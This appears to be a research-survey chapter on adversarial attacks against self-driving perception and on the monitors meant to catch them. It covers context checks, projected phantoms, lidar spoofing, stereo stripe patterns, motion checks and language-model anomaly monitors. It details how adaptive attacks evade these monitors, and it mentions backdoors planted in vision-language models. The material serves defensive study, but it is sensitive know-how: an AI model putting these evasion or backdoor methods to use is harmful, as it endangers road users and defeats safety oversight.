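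The attacker gets one attempt and never learns how the system responded. An attempt succeeds only if the chosen object gets the chosen false label and the whole list passes the rule. On VOC, when the attacker had a copy of the detector and could change each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels, random plans succeeded 30% of the time and plans that respected context succeeded 71% of the time. Against three detectors that the attacker had no access to, random plans succeeded 14–18% of the time and context-respecting plans 23–28%. When the limit was raised to 30 levels, context-respecting plans succeeded 93% of the time against the known detector and 49–57% against the unknown ones.

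Attackers do need to know which pairs the rule allows. They will rarely know this exactly, as Cai and colleagues concede, but they can make a good guess. In an earlier paper, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) compared how often objects occur together in VOC and in COCO, and found an average correlation of 0.90. Which objects belong together in everyday photographs is mostly common knowledge, so the defender can't keep it secret.

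The COCO results show a further weakness of the pair rule. With noise of up to 30 levels and a known detector, even random plans succeeded 55% of the time on COCO, compared with 35% on VOC. COCO pictures contain more objects, so presumably more pairs have appeared together at least once. A single training picture of a towed boat at a stop sign, for example, makes that pair acceptable in every later scene. Varied training data reduces false alarms about unusual but real scenes, but it also gives the attacker more labels to choose from. The designer can require a pair to have occurred more than some minimum number of times, which leaves the attacker fewer labels but causes more false alarms.

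### What the check still costs the attacker

A context check limits which false labels an attacker can use. In ADC's results, most attacks still beat the check, but it reduced the success rate of wrong-label attacks on VOC from 97% to 80%, and of invented-object attacks from 91% to 66%. Attacks also tended to succeed less often in pictures with more objects, probably because the attacker had to keep more of them consistent.

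The check doesn't always force an attacker to alter several objects. When Yin and colleagues confined the noise to the target object, wrong-label attacks on VOC still fooled both the detector and the monitor 59% of the time. On COCO, attacks that hid objects with confined noise had an overall success rate of 73%, slightly higher than with noise across the whole picture.

All of these attackers could edit the image file, which in a car would mean breaking into the camera's data. Somebody with a roll of tape can alter one sign, but can't make the road look like water. Having to change several objects is therefore a much greater obstacle for an attacker on the street than one would expect from the percentages. Changing several objects also gives other safeguards more evidence, since a street that turns into a lake contradicts the map and the previous second of video.

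That obstacle matters only if the attacker needs a label that doesn't fit the scene. Yin and colleagues noticed that their language-model check could not catch a bus relabelled as a car. They argued that attacks which respect context are "likely to be less disruptive", since a driverless car will avoid hitting a bus even if it mistakes the bus for a car. If that held generally, the check would be very valuable, because the false labels it missed would be harmless.

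It holds for the bus, but other cases on the road go the other way:

| Real object | False report | Fits the scene? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Car | Yes | Small |
| Stop sign | Bowl | No | Car may not stop |
| Stop sign | Speed-limit sign | Usually | Car may not stop |
| Red light | Green light | Yes | Car may enter crossing traffic |
| Pedestrian | Nothing | Usually | Car may hit the person |

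The two stop-sign rows have the same effect, because an attacker who wants a car to run a stop sign can use any label other than "stop sign". A check that rules out 70 of 79 false labels still leaves nine, and the attacker needs only one. Ruling out labels therefore protects much less against an attacker who only wants to remove a true label than against one who needs a particular, out-of-place label, such as someone who wants a car to detect a stop sign in the middle of a motorway and brake.

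Some road objects also have opposite meanings but appear in the same places. *BadToken* (2025) gives an example with a model that takes images and text. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model err when a picture contains a certain trigger. The model reported a green light in all 50 pictures of red lights with the trigger, and never made this error without it. A green light at a junction is as ordinary as a red one, so a check on which objects belong together would not flag the error. The Dallas rules about crossing traffic might have caught it.

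*FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on real traffic signs as the trigger. In one example, the attacked model reported no traffic sign where there was a speed limit, and advised the driver to carry on. A context check would probably miss this error, because roads often have no visible sign. In another, the model mistook a 120 km/h limit for a stop sign and advised stopping immediately. A check would have a good chance of catching that, because stop signs rarely stand on roads that fast.

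Hidden pedestrians are the most serious gap, because a street seldom looks odd when a person is missing from it. Li and colleagues' monitor scored 0.97 or better on hidden objects, but it could use the region's appearance, and the ADC attack later got most hidden objects past it. Checks on depth and motion, covered in the next section, are better suited to finding a person the labels omit.

### Where the contest stood in 2026

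The scores above 0.95 come from 2020 tests against attackers who did not account for the monitor. Attackers have since learned to exploit context, and the newer defences rely less on which objects usually occur together.

Part of the reason is that object detectors already use context. The detectors attacked by Cai and colleagues (2021) had no separate context check. Medium-strength noise aimed at one object in VOC images produced the desired false label in 29% of attempts, averaged over six detectors unknown to the attacker. When the attack also changed or added other objects to suit the label, and was allowed up to six tries, the average rose to 46%. With random objects and the same limit on tries, it was 40%, so most of the gain did not depend on the objects suiting the label, though suitable objects helped somewhat.

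More recent work points the same way. *SABER* (2025) placed adversarial objects in three-dimensional driving scenes and found that detectors which build an overhead view rely too much on learned expectations about the surroundings. *ConSeg* (2025) describes a backdoor that exploits stable pairings, such as pedestrians near pavements, and concedes that it may work less well where the pairings are irregular. *ContextShift* (2026) measured the dependence directly by moving COCO objects onto backgrounds that suited them to different degrees. Its measure of fit, normalized pointwise mutual information, is a graded alternative to the pair rule:

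fit = log[*p*(object and background) ÷ (*p*(object) × *p*)] ÷ −log *p*(object and background)

The value is −1 if the two never occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always do. *ContextShift* also found that training on objects in altered contexts made detectors more accurate and less dependent on an object's surroundings.

Even without an attack, a detector that prefers labels that suit the scene will tend to make errors that also suit the scene, and a context check will pass them. None of the attack experiments measured this effect. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that detectors may report absent objects where such objects usually appear, and may ignore real ones against rare backgrounds.

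The same paper uses the dependence as a defence. A detector's confidence in a normal object varies with the background, but its confidence in a backdoor trigger stays high in any scene. The monitor can therefore vary the background and treat a label as suspicious if the detector's confidence in it stays high throughout. This works against planted triggers but gives no obvious protection against tape on a sign.

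Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, dropped co-occurrence altogether. Their monitor, developed at the chip company Qualcomm, compares two vision models on the same driving picture. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. A pair of detections matches if the two overlap by at least half and have the same label. The consistency score is

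*C* = 2 × matches ÷ (number of boxes + number of outlines)

which is a simpler way of writing the formula in the paper. With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 7 matches, *C* is 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78. A low score triggers the alarm.

The researchers tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving pictures. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier, every pair scored above 0.85 and the best reached 0.999. Surprisingly, the models in the best pairs had similar designs. An attack on one model often disrupted the other too, but the two then made different mistakes and so disagreed even more.

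Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack meant to fool both models while keeping their outputs alike. It ruined both models' accuracy and produced an average consistency of 0.52, compared with about 0.1 for an attack on the box model alone. Clean pictures averaged 0.91, so the monitor could still tell most attacked pictures from clean ones, with a score of 0.95. It did far better than the 2020 monitor did against ADC, but Chen and colleagues wrote the attack themselves and say it could be improved.

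The attacks in the main tests also disrupted detections throughout the picture, which makes them easy to notice. If both models agree on all 20 objects in a street scene and an attack changes one label in one model, 19 matches remain and *C* is 0.95, higher than for the average clean picture. A threshold on the whole picture would miss this attack, even if the changed object was the only stop sign. The researchers report that the monitor did detect a physical patch designed to make a model misdetect traffic signs, so some attacks on a single target do have a large enough effect to be caught. To catch subtler attacks, a monitor would have to compare the two models object by object, and each ordinary disagreement over a distant car or a half-hidden cyclist could then cause a false alarm.

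## Checks on light, depth, shadows and motion

A check on which objects belong together accepts any false label that fits the scene, and attackers have had little trouble finding such labels. Physical checks use other evidence. A real pedestrian rises above the road surface, blocks laser light and moves at a few miles an hour. A false detection of a pedestrian can fit the scene and still lack all of these properties.

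### A pedestrian made of light

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested the driver-assistance systems of the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, both commercial products, with "phantoms". A phantom is a flat image that a camera system takes for a real object. On a closed road they projected a picture of a person onto the ground ahead of a Tesla travelling at 18 mph. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph. The Mobileye gave its driver false notifications about a projected road sign.

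A phantom can work even when it is very brief. The researchers hid a stop sign for half a second in the corner of an advertisement on a 42-inch television, which stood in for a roadside billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. In a separate test with a projector, the car detected every stop sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. According to JNS's *Israeli cyber experts manage to fool autonomous vehicle systems with phantom images*, 125 milliseconds was enough in some billboard advertisements, and lane markings projected from a drone could guide the car into the opposite lane.

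The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing where the projected person appeared. The researchers concluded that the car relied on the camera anyway, to avoid the potentially fatal error of missing a real pedestrian. That caution is reasonable, and Uber's car in Tempe had too little of it. But with this approach, a second sensor gives no protection against phantoms unless the designers let it overrule the camera.

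A check on duration would catch the briefest phantoms, since a real stop sign doesn't vanish as a car approaches it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, describes one such monitor, which flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing between video frames. The drawback is delay, because a car at 30 mph covers nearly seven metres in half a second, and a real sign may be visible for only that long between two lorries.

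### Four small models

Nassi and colleagues' own defence, GhostBusters, works on a single camera. When the perception system detects a road sign, GhostBusters crops that part of the picture and passes it to four small neural networks:

1. The context model receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign would make sense there. A signpost is a likely place, and the middle of the road is not.
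2. The surface model receives the sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves showing through the sign suggest a projection.
3. The light model receives only the brightness. A projected sign gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
4. The depth model receives a map of how each part of the picture shifts between frames as the car moves. Near things shift more than distant ones, while a projection on a wall shifts together with the wall.

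A fifth network combines what the other four extract and decides whether the sign is real. The whole process takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a fast graphics processor.

On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms with no false alarms. A single larger network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, missing four times as many. The full committee also did better than any version with a model removed, though removing one can make little difference. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, described a detector without a depth model that scored 0.99 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used for the context monitors, so adding depth could improve that score by at most 0.01.

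The individual models are less reliable than these scores suggest. In 90% of the images, the four models did not all agree, so at least one of them was wrong. Their mistakes evidently differ enough for the fifth network to correct them. The committee was also more accurate than the individual models, by over 50% on average, against eight attack methods that used full knowledge of the networks.

GhostBusters raised no false alarms in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 1,700, even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs. The researchers recorded the real signs at night in city streets and the phantoms on nine surfaces, then split the images into training and test sets, so the test images probably resembled the training images. GhostBusters also checks only road signs, so detecting the projected pedestrian that made the Tesla brake would require a separate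 committee.

Newer phantoms don't need projected light. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes anamorphic images, flat pictures distorted so that they look solid from one viewpoint, which fooled several detectors. If someone printed such an image on the road, the light model would have little to detect, and catching it would depend mostly on context and depth.

### A person who moves like a car

PercepGuard, described in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), tests whether an object moves as its label implies. It is designed to catch attacks that change a real object's label. For example, an attack could make a vehicle's camera system label the car in front as a pedestrian, causing the vehicle to brake on a highway. The check has three steps.

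1. For each object, collect the boxes that the perception system has drawn around it in successive frames. Each box consists of four numbers: the position of its centre (*x*, *y*), its height and its width.
2. Feed the boxes one at a time to a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the track and outputs the kind of object that usually moves this way.
3. After at least five frames, raise an alarm if this answer differs from the perception system's label.

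If a bounding box stays in the centre of the picture while the car carrying the camera drives at 40 mph, it almost certainly marks a vehicle ahead. A "person" label would conflict with that motion. A monitor can detect this conflict without examining the pixels, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

The researchers tested PercepGuard on real driving videos and in the CARLA simulator, against an attacker who wanted cars labelled as people. Recall counts only the labels the attacker changed, while the last column covers all attempts. The picture is 416 by 416 pixels.

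| What the attacker controls | Recall | Attempts that fooled both |
|---|---|---|
| 60-pixel patch, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% |
| 20-pixel patch, adaptive attack | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40-pixel patch, adaptive attack | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60-pixel patch, adaptive attack | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Over half the picture, adaptive attack | 42.4% | 51% |
| 60-pixel patch, monitor also has speed data (simulated) | 99.4% | 0.6% |
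| The same, with the car's speed sensor also compromised | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| The same, with speed sensor and lidar both compromised | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The 51% follows from the paper's own formula. Its table prints 62.7%, which does not fit the other figures in that row.

An adaptive attacker can't easily move a car's bounding box around the image, but can make it tall and narrow like a pedestrian's. This works when the car and the camera car travel at the same speed, because their relative motion is then small, as it would be if the camera car were standing still near a pedestrian. Adding the camera car's own speed to the check removes the ambiguity, because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at 30 mph. Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising recall from 86% to 99%, but the 86% comes from real videos and the 99% from simulated traffic with fewer kinds of object. The drop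 to 85% when the attacker also falsifies the speed is better evidence that the data helps.

In road tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck and followed it with a dashcam, and in other runs they used a projector. PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks, missing two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph. It caught every adaptive attack, but the screen was only large enough for a 20-pixel patch, and PercepGuard had done almost as well against patches of that size in the computer tests. The researchers estimate that a screen large enough for the 60-pixel patch would cost about $40,000, and that a used projector bright enough to evade PercepGuard in daylight would cost $375,000.

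False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using PercepGuard. It wrongly flagged 5% of real objects in the driving videos and 8% in the simulator. If errors were independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 64% of scenes with 20 objects. PercepGuard's speed is also less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers say that five frames take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but they measured the five-frame minimum on videos with five frames a second, where five frames cover most of a second. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so five frames may not be enough at the higher frame rate.

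Other groups have found lower scores. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians, and reported an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real. PercepGuard's original figures would give an F1 of about 0.97 on an equal mix of attacked and normal tracks. The researchers who ran the 2023 test had a rival defence, which scored slightly higher.

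PercepGuard rarely detects attacks that leave an object's label unchanged. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted bounding boxes slightly so that the victim car would predict the wrong path for a correctly labelled vehicle. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 such scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes attacks that draw a camera drone towards the target it is following. PercepGuard flagged 2.8% of one version on average, which is below its 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, so an alarm would not be evidence of this attack.

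### Laser pulses that should have stopped

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times each reflection to get one point at a measured distance. An attacker with a laser can send false reflections to the sensor. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that 60 false points could make three detectors report a car five to eight metres ahead in over 80% of attempts. A real car that close returns about 2,000 points. The detectors accepted so few because a car partly hidden behind another vehicle also returns few points, and they had not learned to check whether anything stood in front of the car they reported.

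Their monitor, CARLO, adds that check. If a pulse reaches the road behind a reported car, it must have passed through the place where the car is supposed to be. CARLO therefore calculates

*g* = points behind the box ÷ all points in the direction of the box

A solid car stops most of the pulses, so *g* is low. If an attacker fakes a car with 60 points where a real one would return 2,000, about 1,940 pulses carry on to whatever is behind, and *g* is about 97%. With 200 false points, the most the researchers' equipment could reliably produce, *g* is still about 90%. CARLO rejects boxes with a very high *g* and accepts those with a very low one. For the rest, it runs a slower test, which divides the box into 25-centimetre cells and counts how many of them a laser pulse has crossed. The average time is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

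When the attack used 200 false points, CARLO cut its success rate from over 95% to under 9.5%. The average success rate against CARLO over all attack strengths was about 5.5%. CARLO detected around 95% of the fake vehicles, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were for fakes. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on a normal road, because the researchers had added fakes throughout the test recordings. Every real vehicle that CARLO wrongly rejected was at least 40 metres away.

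Sun and colleagues also measured CARLO's effect on the detector's own mistakes, which few of these studies do. CARLO removed some false detections that no attacker had caused, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle. On cars that were moderately hard to detect, one detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 76.9% to 78.6%, while the other's hardly changed. The gain is small, but the check did not reduce accuracy elsewhere.

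The researchers' adaptive attack also failed. It was meant to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space, but the attacker could only move the false points as a rigid group. An attacker who moved each point separately might do better.

A more effective attack makes real cars fail the check. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 retest, placed 200 false points behind real vehicles, which made CARLO significantly worse at recognising them as real. If a distant car returns 100 points and an attacker adds 200 behind it, *g* rises to 67%, as if most of the pulses had passed through the car. A monitor that deletes vehicles it classes as fake would then delete a real one. The retest also found that CARLO stopped ordinary fakes only when they were close in front of the self-driving car.

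*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) examines each detected object's shadow, the region behind it where a lidar gets no reflections. It traces rays from the sensor past the object's edges to find where the shadow should be, then checks whether that region is as empty as expected. If it isn't, a second model classifies the object as either a ghost or a real object whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points. The reported accuracy is over 94%, with a processing time of 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. In the 2021 retest, Shadow-Catcher gave limited protection even against simple attacks because it had difficulty with noisy shadows. A tall object behind a low one is enough to put genuine points where the shadow should be.

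Shadows can also reveal an object that the perception system has missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searches the lidar data for empty regions and traces them back to whatever must be casting them. A car that an attacker has hidden from the detector still blocks laser light. PercepGuard can't detect this attack, because a missing object has no label or track to compare.

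### Crooked radars and mud on the lens

Most sensor faults have no attacker behind them. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, applied physical rules to roadside sensors that supply automated vehicles with a shared picture of traffic. For each reported object, the system multiplies several factors between 0 and 1:

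belief that it exists = trust in sensor × in view × not hidden × track quality × on the road × possible size and speed

The method distinguishes belief that an object does not exist from undecided belief, where the sensor data can't settle whether it exists. A low value for any of the first three factors moves belief to undecided, while a low value for the last three moves it towards non-existence. The probability of existence is the belief that the object exists plus half of the undecided belief.

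Suppose a sensor has a trust factor of 0.9 and reports a well-tracked object 3.5 metres outside the mapped road. The road factor drops to 0.37, and the probability that the object exists is about 38%. If a lorry should instead have hidden the object from the sensor, the probability is 50%, which means the report carries no information. Another rule treats anything under two metres long and wide but faster than 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, as undecided. Small motor scooters can legitimately break that rule, so it is better to leave such objects undecided than to declare them non-existent.

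The researchers simulated three faults. When they turned one of 12 highway radars by a few degrees, that radar missed more of the objects its neighbours detected, and the probability of existence fell along the stretch it covered. When they made a radar too quick to confirm new objects, its neighbours appeared to miss more, because they couldn't confirm the false objects it reported. A splash of mud on one of two lidars at a junction made that lidar miss more objects.

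Geissler and colleagues identified each fault by comparing averages over five-second intervals with fault-free traffic. This suits persistent faults such as a misaligned radar, but a pedestrian mislabelled for one second would barely change the averages. They report neither recall nor a false-alarm rate. The clearest signs of a fault also came from disagreement between overlapping sensors, so the results depended more on having a second measurement than on the plausibility rules.

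### What an attacker has to change

An attacker has to change a measurement to get past a physical check; choosing a more plausible false label isn't enough. Faking a nearby car convincingly takes about 2,000 lidar points, but the attacker's equipment can produce only 200. Disguising a moving car as a pedestrian requires changing how its bounding box moves across the image. Physical rules also have fewer exceptions than rules about which objects appear together. No car's bodywork lets nine in ten laser pulses through, whereas a boat can appear near a stop sign when someone is towing it.

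The results fit this explanation. Adaptive attacks got past the 2020 context monitor in 57% to 86% of attempts, but got past PercepGuard in at most 12.6% when the attacker could use only a patch. Man and colleagues also ran both systems on driving videos and found that PercepGuard balanced recall and false alarms better. The context monitor's performance varied with the number of objects in view, while PercepGuard's stayed steady.

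But the attackers were not equally strong. Those who beat the context monitor could alter pixels anywhere in the picture, and when attackers could alter more than half the picture, about half their attempts against PercepGuard succeeded. Some of the advantage of physical checks therefore comes from limits on the attacker's equipment, such as the 200-point limit of one laboratory's laser in 2020. These limits loosen as equipment improves.

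Physical checks also have gaps that need no attacker at all.

Motion provides little information about stationary objects. From a moving car, a standing person and a mailbox drift across the picture in much the same way, so PercepGuard can use only the shape of the bounding box to tell them apart. If the camera car is stationary too, GhostBusters' depth model has no shift between frames to use. McAfee's taped speed-limit sign would pass every check in this section because it is a real sign on a real post, with normal light and depth, and a sign that reads 85 moves across the picture the same way as one that reads 35.

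A motion check needs several frames, so short tracks are a problem. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be in the car's path before the check has enough frames. The car's first response then has to come from the perception system alone, though a later alarm can still increase or reduce the braking.

An object carried by a vehicle moves like the vehicle, so its motion may not match its label. PercepGuard would probably flag a bicycle on a roof rack or a worker standing on the back of a refuse truck, even though both labels are correct. The alarm would be useful for a load of stop signs on a pickup, since nobody should obey them. For the worker, it would be dangerous if the car responded by dropping the label "person" and treating the worker as part of the truck. That danger is a good reason to follow Man and colleagues' recommendation to warn the planner of an anomaly rather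 than instruct it to ignore the object.

### Stripes that change the distance

All these checks depend on reliable physical evidence. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described a way to corrupt one common kind of evidence, the distance measured by a pair of cameras.

A stereo system finds the same spot in the left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

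distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a disparity of 10 pixels means an object is 12 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every five pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches the neighbouring stripes in the right picture as well as it matches its own image. If the system picks an adjacent stripe, the disparity becomes 15 or 5 pixels, and the object appears to be 8 or 24 metres away.

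*DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity through the matching cost *C*, which is low when two spots look alike. For a spot *x*, a disparity *d* and a pattern that repeats every *s* pixels,

*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*) for any whole number *n*

so the system has several equally good answers and no reason to prefer the true one.

The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, in traditional algorithms and in AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi pointed out that a striped fence, for example, could cause the same error without an attacker.

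Not every small striped sticker fools a depth system. *DepthVanish* found that repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect: the system estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. The attack needed a pattern with more carefully designed spacing. The Florida team reports that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it strategically, which is compatible with that result. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) used textures designed for whole objects, which made stereo models estimate wrong distances and could blend the object into its background.

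A monitor that used stereo depth to detect flat phantoms would also have this weakness. Stripes could make it reject a real vehicle because the measured distance didn't fit the vehicle's apparent size. GhostBusters gets depth from one moving camera, but it also has to match points between images, so repeated patterns might cause the same kind of error. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The Florida team corrects the depth estimate itself. For traditional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The university's announcement gives no error rates for either fix. Without such a fix, a car could act on the shorter of two conflicting distances. This would protect against stripes that make an obstacle seem farther away, but an attacker could still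 make the car brake for no reason.

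## Language and vision-language models as monitors

Most physical checks would accept the traffic lights in Gilpin's example of a truck carrying them as cargo, since the lights are solid and have the right shape. Her rules could have covered this case, but only if somebody had anticipated it and written a rule for it. Another car might encounter a stop sign printed on a billboard or a T-shirt, which would also have to be anticipated.

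ConceptNet was meant to supply ready-made commonsense knowledge, but it led Gilpin's monitor to treat a hamburger as an animal. From 2023, researchers turned to large language models instead. These models are trained on an enormous amount of text, including a great deal about trucks, cargo and billboards. They accept descriptions of new situations in ordinary words, so engineers don't have to foresee each situation. However, they have no written rules to inspect, and they may give different answers when the same scene is described differently.

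### Four questions about every object

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor motivated by two failures of Tesla cars. In one, the car detected a stream of traffic lights that the truck ahead was carrying. In the other, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards.

1. Twice a second, an object detector searches the camera image for entries in a long vocabulary, which pairs objects with places such as "near the road".
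2. A program inserts the resulting list into a prompt for a language model.
3. For each object, the model answers four questions: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. The model labels each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

The prompt includes a worked example, a pedestrian with a bright green balloon that a car might take for a green light.

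The researchers rebuilt both Tesla failures in the CARLA simulator and added scenes with out-of-place objects, such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. The monitor caught 92% of the 50 anomalies. It also raised false alarms on 22% of normal readings, a rate that rose to 46% in ordinary drives past working traffic lights. With a perfect list in place of the detector's, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%, so errors in the detector's list caused most of the mistakes.

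The 92% is less impressive because the scoring favoured recall. The researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised even one alarm while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms reading by reading. In the runs that contained an anomaly, the false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten readings, or five seconds.

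Elhafsi and colleagues also measured how well the monitor detected the car's own perception errors, such as a misclassified object. It flagged 9% of the readings with an error and 42% of those without one, which is worse than guessing. An older kind of monitor, which estimates how uncertain the detector is, caught 80% of the errors with a similar false-alarm rate. The design partly explains the language model's poor result. The list it received came from a different detector than the one that steered the car, so it never saw the car's own labels and could not check them.

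In a separate experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while a distracting object lay on the table. The language model mostly agreed with people about which objects were confusing. However, when the object resembled a block or bowl, the model flagged 83% of failed runs and 90% of successful ones, so its flags did not help predict which of these runs would fail.

### A fast test and a slow choice

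A language model that reasons at length is too slow for a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group, therefore splits the monitor into two parts.

The fast part uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers store the embeddings of many scenes that the vehicle has handled safely. In the simplest version, a new scene with embedding *e* gets the score

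score(*e*) = −max<sub>*i*</sub> [*e* · *e*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ (|*e*| |*e*<sub>*i*</sub>|)]

where the *e*<sub>*i*</sub> are the stored embeddings. The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and lower when they differ, so the score is high if nothing in the store resembles the new scene. The threshold sits at the level that 95% of the stored scenes stay below when each is compared with the others. About 5% of ordinary scenes will therefore trigger an alarm by design.

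An alarm starts the slow part, in which a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly matters and, if it does, selects a fallback action from a short list. Meanwhile the vehicle follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback, which in practice means slowing down. In 500 simulated flights of a delivery drone, this planner always reached the landing site that the language model selected. A planner that kept fallbacks available without accounting for the model's delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the model responded did so in 15%.

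These figures show that the drone could carry out the choice, not that the choice was right. They also assume an answer within 1.5 seconds. In the researchers' tests over a network connection, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9. A drone can hover for 18.9 seconds, but a car at 30 mph would travel about 250 metres in that time. The embedding test took 0.03 to 0.32 seconds, depending on the model.

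In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual events around an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The rule-based monitors lacked this ability to dismiss harmless oddities. On the real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast test, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

### Reading a list and seeing the picture

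A monitor that works from a list of objects has no information about anything the list omits. If the detector finds the traffic lights but misses the truck, the scene looks ordinary. False details in the list can also mislead the monitor. The detector in these experiments sometimes described a real stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", which made a normal junction look anomalous. On the simulated driving scenes, Sinha and colleagues' best embedding test was 70% accurate with the detector's own text and 94% accurate with corrected lists. A monitor in a car on the road would not have corrected lists.

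A vision-language model can process the image directly. On the same scenes, GPT-4V, an early model of this kind, detected 89% of anomalies with a 10% false-alarm rate when it reasoned step by step. That was better than any method that relied on the uncorrected text.

A later retest was much less favourable. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, gave GPT-4o simulated scenes from the same collection and scored it frame by frame:

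| Scene | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% | 3% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30% | 6% |
| Strange object, such as an elephant | 62% | 8% |
| All scenes | 33% | 3% |

GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4V, so it is unlikely to be that much worse at the task. The prompt and the choice of frames probably account for most of the gap, which is a reason to distrust any single score for such a monitor. The order of the rows is still informative. An elephant on the road is odd in itself, but the monitor has to recognise the billboard as a billboard before the sign on it becomes odd.

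Ronecker and colleagues also built a monitor that compares each object in the picture with objects from normal drives. It caught 44% of the anomalies, but its false-alarm rate was 17%. It caught 54% of the traffic lights on a truck, more than GPT-4o did, but it sometimes flagged an ordinary object such as a street lamp, probably because nothing in the stored drives looked quite like it.

### Photographs from real roads

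*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) moved the test from simulation to real driving photographs from CODA, a public collection of unusual road scenes. Its method, SAVANT, first has a VLM describe the scene in four layers: the street, the signs and signals, the things that can move, and the weather and light. The model then receives the picture with its own description and judges whether anything is out of place.

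The researchers compared several versions on a balanced test set, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published recall and precision.

| What the model judges from | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, with one yes-or-no question | 62% | 16% |
| Free description only | 40% | 10% |
| Four-layer description only | 92% | 38% |
| Picture, with instructions to go through the four layers | 94% | 38% |
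| Picture and four-layer description | 90% | 20% |
| The same, with automatically tuned prompts | 90% | 13% |

Brusnicki and colleagues stress that going through the layers raised recall, but it also more than doubled the false alarms, so part of the gain came from the model's greater tendency to label things anomalous. The benefit of the picture is clearest between the third and fifth rows, where adding it to the same description nearly halved the false alarms and left recall almost unchanged.

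Brusnicki and colleagues got the most practical result from a much smaller model, an open one with 7 billion parameters that they trained on thousands of photographs labelled this way. Its recall rose from 48% to 91%, its false-alarm rate was about 3%, and it answered in 0.08 seconds. The best large models in their comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, took 25 to 29 seconds and had recall of 70% and 77%, respectively, when asked the single yes-or-no question.

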